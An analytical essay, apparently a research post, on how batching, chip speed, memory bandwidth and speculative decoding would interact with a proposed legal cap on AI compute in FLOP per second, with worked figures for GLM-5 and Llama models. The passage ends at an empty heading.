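Fast streams are expensive because they need small batches, which leave fewer users to share the cost of each chip. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues chart, raising the speed per user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cuts each chip's throughput by a factor of about 30, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

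The first increases in single-stream speed reduce throughput only a little. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200* lists the best results for prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, all with 4-bit weights. The throughput figures count both prompt and output tokens.

| Tokens per second per user | Throughput per chip (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 3,641 | $0.13 |
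| 50 | 2,792 | $0.17 |
| 75 | 2,054 | $0.23 |
| 100 | 1,527 | $0.31 |

Going from 30 to 75 tokens per second, a factor of 2.5, raises the cost by less than 80 percent. Cost rises much faster at higher speeds. In SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on GB200 NVL72*, going from 100 to 150 tokens per second cuts throughput per chip from 1,411 to 339 and raises the cost from $0.37 to $1.52. A sixfold price for 2.5 times the speed could therefore reflect either the steeper rise in cost at high speeds or a large profit margin.

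Erdil's simple formula doesn't produce such a steep curve because it assumes that the links can carry any amount of data at once. Under that assumption, the operator can keep the batch at the crossover size while spreading the model over more chips, so the fastest possible stream costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. With realistic links, operators who want more speed have to shrink the batch, and they lose much of the saving from sharing each read of the weights.

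Each token takes about the same arithmetic in a fast stream as in a slow one, so a chip performs fewer FLOP/s when its total throughput falls. In the configuration that Shan and colleagues chart, a chip serving each user at 260 tokens per second performs roughly a thirtieth as many FLOP/s as one serving each user at 25 tokens per second.

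## What a cap on operations performed takes away first

A law could limit the number of operations per second that an operator's chips actually perform. As such a cap tightens, it first removes arithmetic capacity that the chips weren't using, then reduces the total number of tokens they can produce. It slows a single stream only when it is extremely low. GLM-5, which generated 494 tokens per second for one user on eight B200s, would begin to slow at a cap of about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is 2.5 million times higher.

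### Total output and the speed of each stream

Let *F* be the cap in FLOP/s and *N* the number of active parameters. Each token takes about 2*N* FLOP, so the throughput *X*, in tokens per second, satisfies

$$X\le\frac{F}{2N}.$$

If *n* streams share this equally, each can get at most *F*/(2*Nn*) tokens per second. The hardware has its own limit, *v*<sub>hw</sub>(*n*), which is the highest speed the operator's chips can give each of *n* streams at once. Each stream runs at the lower of the two speeds:

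$$v=\min\left(v_{\text{hw}}(n),\;\frac{F}{2Nn}\right).$$

For a single stream, the cap is the lower limit only if

$$F<2N\,v_{\text{hw}}(1).$$

The right-hand side is the number of FLOP per second the stream uses when it runs as fast as the hardware allows. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and a hardware limit of 50 tokens per second, it is 10^13 FLOP/s.

Erdil's model includes a similar limit on total throughput to represent weak demand. An operator at its cap is in much the same position as one that can't find more customers. It can still serve its existing customers at full speed, but it can't use more of its arithmetic capacity.

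### A 70-billion-parameter model under a tighter cap

On one H100, the dense 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights can generate 295 short sequences at once, each at 48 tokens per second. If a cap cuts the H100's FLOP per second to a tenth, only about 30 sequences can run at that speed, and total output falls to about 1,410 tokens per second.

A hundredfold cut in FLOP per second leaves room for three streams at full speed. A single stream keeps its 48 tokens per second until the cut reaches about 295-fold, and would slow to 14 tokens per second at a thousandfold.

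A measurement from file compression supports this pattern. Software can compress text with a language model's predictions, and decompressing it normally takes one pass per token, as decoding does. *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression* (2026) tested a method that recovers up to six tokens per pass, which adds arithmetic to each pass without adding weights to read. With one stream, recovering six tokens per pass made decompression 5.70 times as fast, so each pass took only about 5 percent longer than a pass for one token. The speedup fell to 1.97 with 256 streams, where each pass took about three times as long, and to 1.36 with 1,024 streams, where each pass took about 4.4 times as long. Because extra arithmetic slowed large batches far more than a single stream, reducing the arithmetic available per second should also slow them far more.

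### GLM-5 under four caps

GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters, according to its model card, *GLM-5*, so each token takes about 8 × 10^10 FLOP. Shan and colleagues count 42 GB of weights per token, which would make this figure 5 percent higher. The table shows what four caps would allow if the operator used the whole allowance for decoding.

| Cap (FLOP/s) | Total tokens per second | Streams at 494 tokens/s | Streams at 50 tokens/s | Speed of a lone stream (tokens/s) |
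|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^20 | 1.25 billion | 2.5 million | 25 million | 494 |
| 10^18 | 12.5 million | 25,000 | 250,000 | 494 |
| 10^16 | 125,000 | 250 | 2,500 | 494 |
| 10^13 | 125 | 0 | 2 | 125 |

The first two rows correspond to Aguirre's cap and his reporting threshold. A cap of 10^16 FLOP/s equals the rated speed of about ten H100s, and 10^13 FLOP/s is about 1 percent of the rated speed of one. Lowering the cap from 10^20 to 10^16 removes 99.99 percent of the permitted output without slowing a single stream.

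With multi-token prediction, the stream would begin to slow at a cap of about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s instead of 4 × 10^13, because the server also does arithmetic for proposed tokens that it then rejects. At a cap of 10^13, an operator would probably switch the feature off to avoid wasting operations.

The cap permits 2.5 million fast streams, but running them all would take 20 million B200s, because TileRT decodes one request at a time on an eight-chip server. Those chips would have a combined rated speed about 900 times the cap. Batching reaches the cap with far fewer chips. SemiAnalysis measured 2,792 tokens per second per B200, counting both prompts and answers, at 50 tokens per second per user. At that rate, about 450,000 chips would produce the 1.25 billion tokens per second that the cap permits.

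### Attention and prompts also use up the allowance

The table counts only arithmetic with weights. GLM-5 also uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, with 78 layers, 64 heads, and up to 2,048 selected tokens for each new one, according to SemiAnalysis. With latent attention of these dimensions, comparing a new token with the selected ones takes about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP, or 28 percent as much as the arithmetic with weights. The indexer also scores every earlier token. If each layer runs its own indexer, this takes about 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP at the maximum context of about 200,000 tokens. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would then allow about 430 million tokens per second instead of 1.25 billion.

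Prompts can make a larger difference, since processing a prompt token takes as much arithmetic with the weights as generating an output token. *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*, by mithils3, cites request profiles from the research group Epoch AI, in which the average query has about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. If the operator processes all the input from scratch, only 12 percent of the tokens the cap allows are output. A cap of 10^20 FLOP per second would then support about 2.9 million streams at 50 tokens per second, averaged over time, instead of 25 million. Epoch AI's profile for agents has 25,000 tokens of input per 1,000 of output, which would reduce the number to just under a million.

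Operators can avoid much of this work by keeping the KV cache from earlier requests in the same conversation. Shan and colleagues describe a planned benchmark that replays recorded sessions with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The median input is 140,000 tokens, and the median share that could come from a stored cache is up to 99.2 percent, which would leave only about 1,100 tokens to process in a typical request. The number of streams a cap supports therefore depends heavily on how much of each prompt is new.

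### Comparison with Google's volume

Google's chief executive announced in May 2026 that the company processes more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products (Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*), or about 1.2 billion per second. The highest cap in the table, 10^20 FLOP/s, would let a single operator running a model like GLM-5 process tokens at almost exactly that rate.

The comparison is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Google's total combines input and output tokens from many models of different sizes. The same volume would take 10^19 FLOP/s if those models averaged 4 billion active parameters, and 10^21 if they averaged 400 billion. Tokens reused from a cache would also take much less arithmetic than the formula assumes.

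mithils3 cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 4 billion tokens per second worldwide. A cap of 10^20 FLOP per second would cover a little under a third of that with a model of GLM-5's size.

Demand is also growing quickly. Google's monthly volume had grown almost sevenfold from the roughly 480 trillion tokens that Pichai gave for a year earlier. Traffic through the interfaces Google sells to developers was about 19 billion tokens per minute in May. By October, it had reached nearly 32 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. At sevenfold growth per year, an operator using a tenth of its allowance would reach a fixed cap in about 14 months. Buying more chips would not let it serve more tokens under the cap, but using smaller models would.

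### Fewer streams or slower ones

When the cap is the limit, it fixes the product of model size, number of streams and speed:

$$N\times n\times v=\frac{F}{2}.$$

The operator decides how to divide the capped compute among users. Suppose an operator uses its full allowance of 10^18 FLOP/s to serve GLM-5 to 250,000 people at 50 tokens per second, and the government lowers the cap to 10^17. The operator could keep 25,000 streams at 50 tokens per second, keep about 2,500 at 494, or keep all 250,000 and slow them to 5. So users might see slower text at caps far above 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, even though the cap doesn't require the operator to slow them down.

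An operator with many subscribers on a flat monthly fee has reason to keep them all, since people who can't get an answer may cancel. Most people read about four words per second, so 5 tokens per second is roughly enough for someone who reads a chat reply as it appears. Large, slow batches also need fewer chips, which saves money for an operator that rents them by the hour.

Speed matters more for voice assistants, where users notice delays, and for agents that write thousands of tokens before anyone reads the result. Google's coding platform Antigravity offers a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash that Pichai describes as 12 times faster than other frontier models. Some companies already charge about six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed.

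A binding cap would make such fast streams more attractive to sell. When chips are scarce, an operator that raises the speed from 30 to 100 tokens per second per user has to charge 2.4 times as much per token to earn the same revenue per chip, going by SemiAnalysis' tests of GLM-5 on B200s. But if the allowance of operations is scarce and chips are idle, the operator can sell the same number of tokens at either speed, so whatever customers pay extra for speed is mostly profit. Even if the operator has to rent the additional chips, the faster setting costs only about 18 cents more per million tokens.

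On a fixed set of chips, lowering the cap could make the remaining streams faster. Based on the same tests, which used about eight input tokens for each output token, a thousand B200s can serve roughly 13,500 users at 30 tokens per second while performing about 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s with the weights. At 100 tokens per second, they can serve about 1,700 users and perform 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If the government set the cap between these two levels, the operator could comply by using smaller batches, which would more than triple the speed for the users it kept. That would work against Aguirre's aim of keeping AI from operating too quickly, at least for customers willing to pay.

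Operators can also offer both speeds. Shan and colleagues report that Xiaomi and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5, created fast services on chips the companies already had. They describe a setup in which software sends urgent requests to servers that decode one sequence at a time and everything else to servers with large batches. An operator can move chips between the two groups from hour to hour. Under a cap of 10^18 FLOP/s, a tenth of the allowance would support about 2,500 GLM-5 streams at 494 tokens per second, and the rest would support 225,000 streams at 50.

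Alternatively, the operator could switch to a smaller model. Halving the active parameters doubles the number of tokens the cap allows, though the answers may get worse. Pichai already encourages customers to make a similar trade, estimating that the top companies could save over a billion dollars a year by moving 80 percent of their work from other frontier models to Gemini 3.5 Flash. A binding cap would give an operator reason to reserve its largest model for requests that need it.

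### When the cap changes nothing

The cap reduces throughput only if the chips would otherwise perform more than *F* operations per second. With long texts and conventional attention, they may perform far fewer, because reading the KV cache already limits the batch.

A thousand H100s have a combined rated speed of 9.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits. If they run Mistral Large 2 with 100,000 tokens of context per sequence, they can use only about 6 percent of that speed, or 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. A cap of 10^17 FLOP/s, a tenth of the rated speed, would not reduce their output. With 1,000 tokens of context, full batches could use nearly all of the rated speed, and the same cap would remove about 90 percent of the possible output.

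Short contexts don't guarantee high utilization either. The highest throughput that SemiAnalysis measured for GLM-5 on B200s, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, was 4,134 tokens per second per chip. At that rate, the arithmetic with weights takes 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about 7 percent of the chip's rated speed at 8 bits and half that share at 4 bits. Attention might add a third to that arithmetic. A cap at a fifth of the chips' rated speed would not have slowed this service.

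A cap set at half of an operator's installed capacity might therefore leave output unchanged. It would still matter later if better software or more users let the operator get more work out of the same chips.

### A legal cap on a fleet and a weaker chip

A legal cap on a fleet leaves each chip as fast as before. Suppose an operator runs the 70-billion-parameter model on a thousand H100s, with one copy per chip, and serves 295,000 short sequences at 48 tokens per second each. If a law limits the fleet to a tenth of its arithmetic, the operator can turn off 900 chips and run full batches on the other hundred, serving 29,500 sequences at the same speed and the same chip cost per token. It could also keep more chips on and spread each copy over several, which would make every stream faster.

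If the government instead required chips with a tenth of the arithmetic speed, a thousand of them could still serve 29,500 sequences at 48 tokens per second. But each chip could handle only about 30 sequences, so the operator would need all thousand chips and ten times as much chip time per token.

Weaker chips also delay the first token. Processing a 2,000-token prompt with this model takes 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP, or about 0.14 seconds on one H100 at its rated speed. A chip with a tenth of the H100's FLOP per second would need 1.4 seconds. One with a 295th would need about 42 seconds, although it could still write the answer at close to the original speed. Under a fleet cap that regulators measure as an average over a minute, a chip could process the prompt at full speed and then idle to bring the average down.

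The effect of the cap depends on the period over which operations are averaged. An H100 decoding for one user could do each token's arithmetic in a short burst at its rated speed and then wait for memory, so its average over a second would be very low. A cap that applied to every microsecond would forbid the burst and have nearly the same effect as requiring a slower chip.

Arithmetic speed matters little for decoding when memory is the limit. Apple's M5 chips have additional units for matrix arithmetic, but *BaseRT* (2026), which tested 15 combinations of model and weight precision on an M5 Pro, found that these units gave no advantage in decoding because they don't raise the memory bandwidth. Its software still ran up to 1.33 times as fast as MLX, another program for running models on Apple chips, mainly because it launched operations more efficiently.

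Aguirre also suggests building a "speed limit" into the hardware, which would stop a model from running faster than a remote governor allows. He writes that one way to do this is to let chips connect only to others on an approved list. Such a restriction could slow a single stream even if the FLOP/s cap were high, because it would limit how many chips can run a model together.

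## What the cap counts: rated chip speed or the arithmetic behind one output

Under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, an operator could run about 2,800 GLM-5 streams at top speed if regulators add up the rated speed of its chips. If they add up the operations the chips perform, it could run about 2.5 million at that speed. If they count only the arithmetic behind each output, they don't add unrelated streams together, so the cap limits neither the number of those streams nor their speed. Aguirre's definitions allow all three readings.

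### Two rates in Appendix A

Aguirre starts from all the computations that could have changed a given output, which he calls its compute causal graph. For a chatbot's answer, the graph includes training the model, preparing the training data and running the model on the prompt. If part of the input came from another AI model, the computations behind that part count too, and so on back to a point where a human changed the input significantly.

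Output compute is the total FLOP in the graph of computations that led to an output. The rate Aguirre wants to cap is the compute added between one output and the next, divided by the time between them. Training doesn't affect this rate because the earlier output's total already includes it. GLM-5 uses about 8 × 10^10 FLOP for each token, so at 494 tokens per second its rate is about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

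In the appendix, Aguirre also approximates the rate of a network doing steady inference as the total speed of the cluster that runs it. This approximation matches his definition only if the whole cluster works on one output and keeps nearly all of its arithmetic circuits busy.

GLM-5 is far from that case. In SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), the stream of 494 tokens per second runs alone on a server with eight B200s. NVIDIA (2026) rates such a server at 7.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers with sparsity and 3.6 × 10^16 without. Even the lower figure is about 900 times the stream's rate under Aguirre's definition.

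Aguirre's other passages don't make clear which rate he means. He wants developers to eventually attach a certified FLOP/s figure to each output, which fits the definition. But he uses rated chip speeds to convert his reporting threshold into numbers of chips.

### GLM-5 at 10^20 FLOP/s

| What regulators count | One stream at 494 tokens/s counts as | Streams allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rated speed of all the operator's chips | 3.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 2,800 |
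| Operations all the chips perform | 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 2.5 million |
| Arithmetic behind one output | 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, not added to other streams | no limit |

The first row assumes that regulators treat all of an operator's servers as one cluster. If each server counts as its own cluster, each is far below the cap, and the operator can run as many as it likes.

Batching narrows the gap between the first two rows. If the cap counts rated chip speed, it allows about 22,000 B200s. At the throughput SemiAnalysis measured with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, these chips could serve roughly 140,000 users at 50 tokens per second each. If the cap counted operations performed instead, it would allow about 2.8 million users with the same mix of prompts and answers, 20 times as many, because the chips in that test used about 5 percent of their rated speed.

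The last row depends on whether the sequences in a batch can affect each other. Aguirre would count a computation unless there is a clear reason to think the output doesn't depend on it. Dense models meet this exception because each sequence has its own row in the matrix multiplications and the rows don't mix.

Some software for mixture-of-experts models breaks this independence. *BASE*, for example, chooses which experts to load for the whole batch, so one user's text can change which experts process another's. By Aguirre's rule, the count for each output would then include the arithmetic for the whole batch. But even 10,000 GLM-5 sequences at 50 tokens per second need only 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 1/2,500 of the cap.

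Long prompts don't bring a single output near the cap either. Processing the 140,000 input tokens of a typical recorded coding session from scratch takes about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP with GLM-5's weights. To exceed 10^20 FLOP/s, the operator would have to finish that work in about a tenth of a millisecond, which would take at least 22,000 B200s working on one prompt.

### When streams exchange results

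Under Aguirre's definition, the arithmetic of separate streams is added together when the streams work together. If one agent reads another's text, the arithmetic that produced the text becomes part of the first agent's causal graph. This fits his description of the limit as applying to an "AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)".

A company could therefore serve any number of separate customers, but a single system of GLM-5 agents that constantly read each other's work would reach the cap at about 2.5 million agents running at 494 tokens per second each. A cap on operations performed would allow the same number of agents, but across the operator's whole fleet instead of in each connected system.

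Compute is harder to count when agents exchange results only occasionally. Suppose 1,000 agents work for an hour, performing about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP in total, or an average of 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and then report to a coordinator. If the coordinator has been writing all along and takes one second to read the reports, the whole hour's work counts toward its next token, and the rate for that second is 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is over the cap. If the coordinator writes nothing while it waits, the same work is averaged over the hour, and the rate is 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. A law would need a fixed averaging period to avoid this inconsistency.

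A cap on the arithmetic behind one output would also need a rule for text of unknown origin. An agent that reads a web page may be reading another model's output, and the operator often can't tell how much computation went into it.

### Rated speed and memory bandwidth

A limit on rated speed is effectively a limit on the number of chips, so it also limits memory bandwidth. With a cap of *F*, an operator can have *F*/*R* chips, each with a bandwidth of *M*. If reading the weights is what limits a single stream, its speed is at most

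$$v\le\frac{F}{R}\times\frac{M}{sN}=\frac{F}{2N}\times\frac{1}{B^{*}},$$

where *N* is the number of active parameters, *s* the bytes per weight and *B*\* the crossover batch size for a dense model. A cap on operations performed would allow *F*/(2*N*). A cap on rated speed therefore slows a single stream at a level *B*\* times higher, which is about 280 times for B200s. Delays between chips widen the gap further, to about 900 times for GLM-5.

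The level in FLOP/s can be calculated from the number of H100s that, according to Erdil, would give each model its fastest single stream. He rates an H100 at 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10^15 for 8-bit ones.

| Model | H100s for the fastest stream | Rated speed (FLOP/s) | Such groups under 10^20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 14 | 2.8 × 10^16 | 3,600 |
| Llama 3 70B, 8-bit | 24 | 4.8 × 10^16 | 2,100 |
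| Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit | 48 | 9.6 × 10^16 | 1,000 |
| Mixtral 8×22B, 16-bit | 125 | 1.25 × 10^17 | 800 |
| GPT-4 (reported design), 16-bit | 460 | 4.6 × 10^17 | 217 |

A rated-speed cap would start to slow a single stream at between 3 × 10^16 and 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, depending on the model. Aguirre's cap is at least 200 times too high to slow one. Even his reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s is about twice the highest figure in the table. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents for monitored facilities is low enough to affect most of these models, but 14 H100s running DeepSeek-V3 at top speed would stay just below it.

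The slowdown would be gradual at first. By Erdil's simpler formula, a cap of about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or eight H100s, would slow Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights by about a third. With two H100s, the stream would run at a fifth of its top speed.

Memory capacity sets a harder limit. GLM-5's weights take up 744 GB at 8 bits. A B200 holds 180 GB, so the operator needs at least five of them, with a combined rated speed of 2.25 × 10^16 FLOP/s. If rated speed were capped below that level, the operator would have to store the weights in fewer bits, keep some of them in much slower memory or switch to other chips. A cap at the same level on operations performed would not slow the stream.

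### Chips designed for the cap

A rated-speed cap would favor chips with more memory bandwidth per rated FLOP. For example, a cap of 10^16 FLOP/s at 8 bits would allow five H100s with a combined bandwidth of about 17 terabytes per second, two B200s with 16, or eight Groq 3 LPUs with 1,200. A single Rubin chip, which NVIDIA's *HGX Platform* rates at 1.75 × 10^16 FLOP/s, would exceed the cap.

The Groq chips' advantage is smaller than it looks because on-chip memory is fast but small. If each chip held half a gigabyte, a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits would need 140 chips. Their combined rated speed would be about 1.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s, over three times that of the 24 H100s in Erdil's fastest setup.

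A chip better suited to such a cap would keep large external memory and remove arithmetic circuits. Nvidia already sells a similar chip in China, where US export controls limit the processing performance of the chips it can supply. Under a rated-speed cap, an operator could replace each H800 with six or seven of the H20-3e chips that Meng and Pan tested and have more than nine times the total memory bandwidth.

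Manufacturers might not need a new design to meet a cap on rated speed. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) multiply the H100's 132 processing blocks by 4,096 operations per clock cycle and a maximum clock speed of 1,830 MHz to get its rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits. If Nvidia locked the chip's arithmetic circuits at half that clock speed, the chip's rating would halve, but its external memory would stay as fast. Regulators would then have to decide whether to trust the lock.

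Total output could still never exceed *F*/(2*N*), since a chip can't perform more operations than its true maximum. But chips with less spare arithmetic capacity would get closer to that bound. Over several hardware generations, a rated-speed cap would become more like a cap on operations performed, and its effect on single streams would weaken.

### Number formats

A chip's rated speed also depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s doing inference. His H100 figure matches that chip's 16-bit speed, but 444 B200s would be needed to reach the same total at 16 bits. His B200 figure matches that chip's speed only at 4 bits, or at 8 bits with sparsity.

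| Format, without sparsity | H100s for 10^18 FLOP/s | B200s for 10^18 FLOP/s |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16-bit | 1,010 | 444 |
| 8-bit | 505 | 222 |
| 4-bit | not supported | 111 |

The choice of number format would change how many GLM-5 streams a rated-speed cap allows. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*, a carbon-footprint document for the eight-chip board, lists 36 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, 72 × 10^15 at 8 bits and 144 × 10^15 at 4 bits, all with sparsity. With the same servers and model, Aguirre's cap would allow about 700 streams at top speed if regulators used the 4-bit figure, and about 5,600 if they used the 16-bit speed without sparsity.

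Headline speeds can also hide differences between servers. Nvidia's HGX page lists the same 4-bit speed with sparsity, 144 × 10^15 FLOP/s, for eight-chip B200 and B300 servers. Without sparsity, the B300 server is rated at 108 × 10^15 FLOP/s and the B200 server at 72 × 10^15.

The number format used to rate chip speed can decide whether a threshold applies. A rack of 72 GB300 chips has a combined rated speed of 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 8 bits and 1.08 × 10^18 at 4 bits. Under Aguirre's rule for fast-linked clusters, the rack would need regular permission from a remote governor only if the rule counted its 4-bit speed.

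One solution is to multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, as US export controls do. A B200 then gets the same score in all three formats, because its speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. This doesn't work for Rubin, whose 8-bit speed is more than four times its 16-bit speed, so its 8-bit score would be more than twice its 16-bit score.

If the cap counted operations performed, the same weighting would give operators a reason to switch to lower-precision arithmetic. A GLM-5 token takes the same number of operations in any format, so if regulators counted a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one, switching from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic would double the number of tokens the cap allows. With an unweighted count, switching would not change that number.

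### What hardware can meter

Regulators can apply a rated-speed cap without a meter, by counting chips and looking up their speeds. To measure operations performed, they need a meter that operators can't falsify. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that such on-chip metering still needs research and development. The H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory accesses and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and operators can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop secure mechanisms, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

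Existing counters also measure something slightly different from FLOP/s. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, calculate utilization from the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix circuits are active, adjusted for clock speed. They tested the method on H100s and GB200s in several number formats, running 500 randomly sized matrix multiplications for each combination. The average error ranged from 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points.

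This counter works the same way in every format, which is convenient for engineers, but a regulator would need to know how many operations the chips did in each format to convert utilization into FLOP/s. A reading of 10 percent on a GB200 means 250 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,000 trillion at 4 bits. Pedersen and colleagues saw the effect while monitoring a training run on 6,144 GB200s. When the researchers switched from a mixture of formats to 16-bit numbers only, measured utilization went up, although the chips performed about as many FLOP/s as before.

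Operators' own software could supply that information, but its figures can be badly wrong even when nobody is cheating. In one training job on 288 chips, the software reported 54 percent utilization, while the hardware counter showed 26 percent. The software had overestimated the model's FLOP about threefold.

The counter is less reliable for decoding than for the large matrix multiplications in these tests, because it includes operations on padding, which inflated Siavashi and colleagues' readings. A law would have to specify whether multiplying by these padded zeros counts.

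*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes the closest thing to a meter for Aguirre's causal graph. In this design, a secure processor beside each AI chip logs the FLOP that the chip performs. When the chip sends data to another chip, the log goes with it. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for chips that appear in both. Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting when data goes back and forth. For a million chips, the log would take up only about 30 MB.

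This design measures the work of whole chips rather than individual users. If a server decodes 250 sequences at once, every answer carries a FLOP count that covers all 250, plus everything else the chips have done since they were last switched on. Two successive logs would give a rate, but only for the whole server and any chips that sent it data. To separate one user's share, the meter would have to track how the software divides the work. The design also assumes that the processor can count its own chip's FLOP accurately. Petrie and Aarne suggest doing this with performance counters, by scanning the code, or by estimating from power use.

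Operators could try to hide links between workloads by passing one workload's results to another as if they were a user's input. Petrie and Aarne would either require an auditor to confirm where such data came from or delay it. They think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to hinder workloads running in parallel. The delay would also slow agents that exchange messages frequently, whatever the FLOP/s cap.

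FLOP may not be the best quantity to meter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also considers memory transfers, traffic between chips, energy and clock cycles, and lists the choice among them as an open research question. It describes licenses that expire after a set amount of work, after which the chip could slow only some functions, such as memory transfers. The chip-level FLOP caps in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* instead shut a chip down once it reaches a set total, so they don't limit its speed before then.

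Slowing memory would affect a single stream much more directly than limiting arithmetic would. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated slower memory on an A100 with matrix multiplications typical of prefill and decoding. Making the chip's shared cache eight times slower to respond cut decoding speed by 80 percent and prefill speed by only 3 percent. Narrowing the connection to external memory to an eighth of its width cut decoding speed by 51 percent. A job limited purely by bandwidth would have lost 87.5 percent, so other delays must already have been slowing the simulated decoding.

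## Where more arithmetic does make one agent faster

Several techniques use otherwise idle arithmetic capacity to speed up a single user's work, so a cap on operations can slow one agent even if it is set above what plain decoding needs. An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps, reading files or web pages and writing between them. Reading long prompts and making many attempts at once require the most arithmetic. For a model of GLM-5's size, the cases below need between 5 × 10^13 and 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is at most 1/2,000 of Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^20.

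### Drafting and checking

In speculative decoding, a small model called the drafter guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It can do this because the guesses already exist, as the tokens of a prompt do.

Suppose the text so far is "she put the kettle on the" and the drafter proposes "stove and sat down". The large model processes these four words in one pass and computes its own probabilities at every position. It might accept "stove" and "and" but reject "sat". "Down" is then discarded too, because it depended on "sat". The large model replaces "sat" with another word, perhaps "waited", so the pass produces three words instead of one.

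The replacement rule keeps the drafter from changing what the large model writes. Let *q* be the probability that the drafter gives a token and *p* the probability that the large model gives it. The large model accepts the drafted token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). After a rejection, it draws the replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, *p* − *q*). A token can therefore reach the output as an accepted draft or as a replacement, and the two probabilities add up to

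$$\min(p,q)+\max(0,\,p-q)=p.$$

Speculative decoding generates each token with the probability the large model would have given it on its own. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) introduced the method with this guarantee in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*.

### Tokens per pass

Suppose the drafter proposes *k* tokens and the large model accepts each with probability *a*, independently of the others. The large model always contributes one token itself, either a replacement or, if it accepts every draft, an extra token at the end. The expected number of tokens per pass is

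$$1+a+a^2+\dots+a^k=\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}.$$

With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, this gives 3.36 tokens. The large model has processed five, so each token it keeps takes about 1.5 times as much arithmetic as in ordinary decoding. Longer drafts bring less and less extra speed for a growing amount of work:

| Drafted tokens | Tokens per pass at 80% acceptance | Large-model arithmetic per token |
|---:|---:|---:|
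| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0× |
| 2 | 2.44 | 1.2× |
| 4 | 3.36 | 1.5× |
| 10 | 4.57 | 2.4× |
| 20 | 4.95 | 4.2× |

For five drafted tokens, Leviathan and colleagues calculate 3.69 times the speed for 1.63 times the operations, ignoring the drafter's own time and operations. Erdil uses (1 − *a*^*k*)/(1 − *a*), which omits the extra token after a fully accepted draft, so it gives 2.95 instead of 3.36 in the example above. He estimated acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 from the token probabilities that commercial providers return for pairs of Llama models.

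### Nearly free for one user, expensive for a full batch

On one H100, reading the weights of the dense 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits takes 20.9 ms, while the arithmetic for five tokens takes about 0.35 ms. Checking four drafted tokens for a single user therefore hardly lengthens the pass. If drafting took no time, the user would get about 160 tokens per second instead of 48. The chip would perform 3.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, up from 6.7 × 10^12 but still less than 2 percent of its rated speed.

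At the crossover batch size of 295 sequences, the chip's arithmetic units are fully busy. Checking five tokens per sequence makes the pass five times as long but yields only 3.36 times as many tokens, so each user drops from 48 to about 32 tokens per second. With four drafts, the extra arithmetic adds no time up to a batch of 295/5, or 59 sequences, because it finishes while the chip is still reading the weights. Beyond about 198 sequences, speculative decoding slows every user down.

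Drafting also narrows a single stream's margin under a cap. Without drafts, the H100's arithmetic rate can fall 295-fold before the stream slows. With four drafts, the stream begins to slow after a 59-fold reduction. The operator would then use fewer drafts, and with none left the stream would be back at 48 tokens per second, 70 percent slower than with four.

*Goose* (2026) describes speculative decoding and batching as competing for the same idle compute. In its tests with Llama-3-8B on an Nvidia 3090, speculative decoding reached its maximum throughput at a batch size of 4 to 8, while ordinary decoding kept gaining from larger batches. The two also compete in Erdil's model, where adding a drafter to Llama 3.1 405B raises the speed of the most efficient setup from 35 to 71 tokens per second and lowers its batch size from 80 to 26. In the lecture for Dwarkesh, Pope names batch size and then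 speculative decoding as effects behind the fast modes that AI companies sell.

### Measured gains

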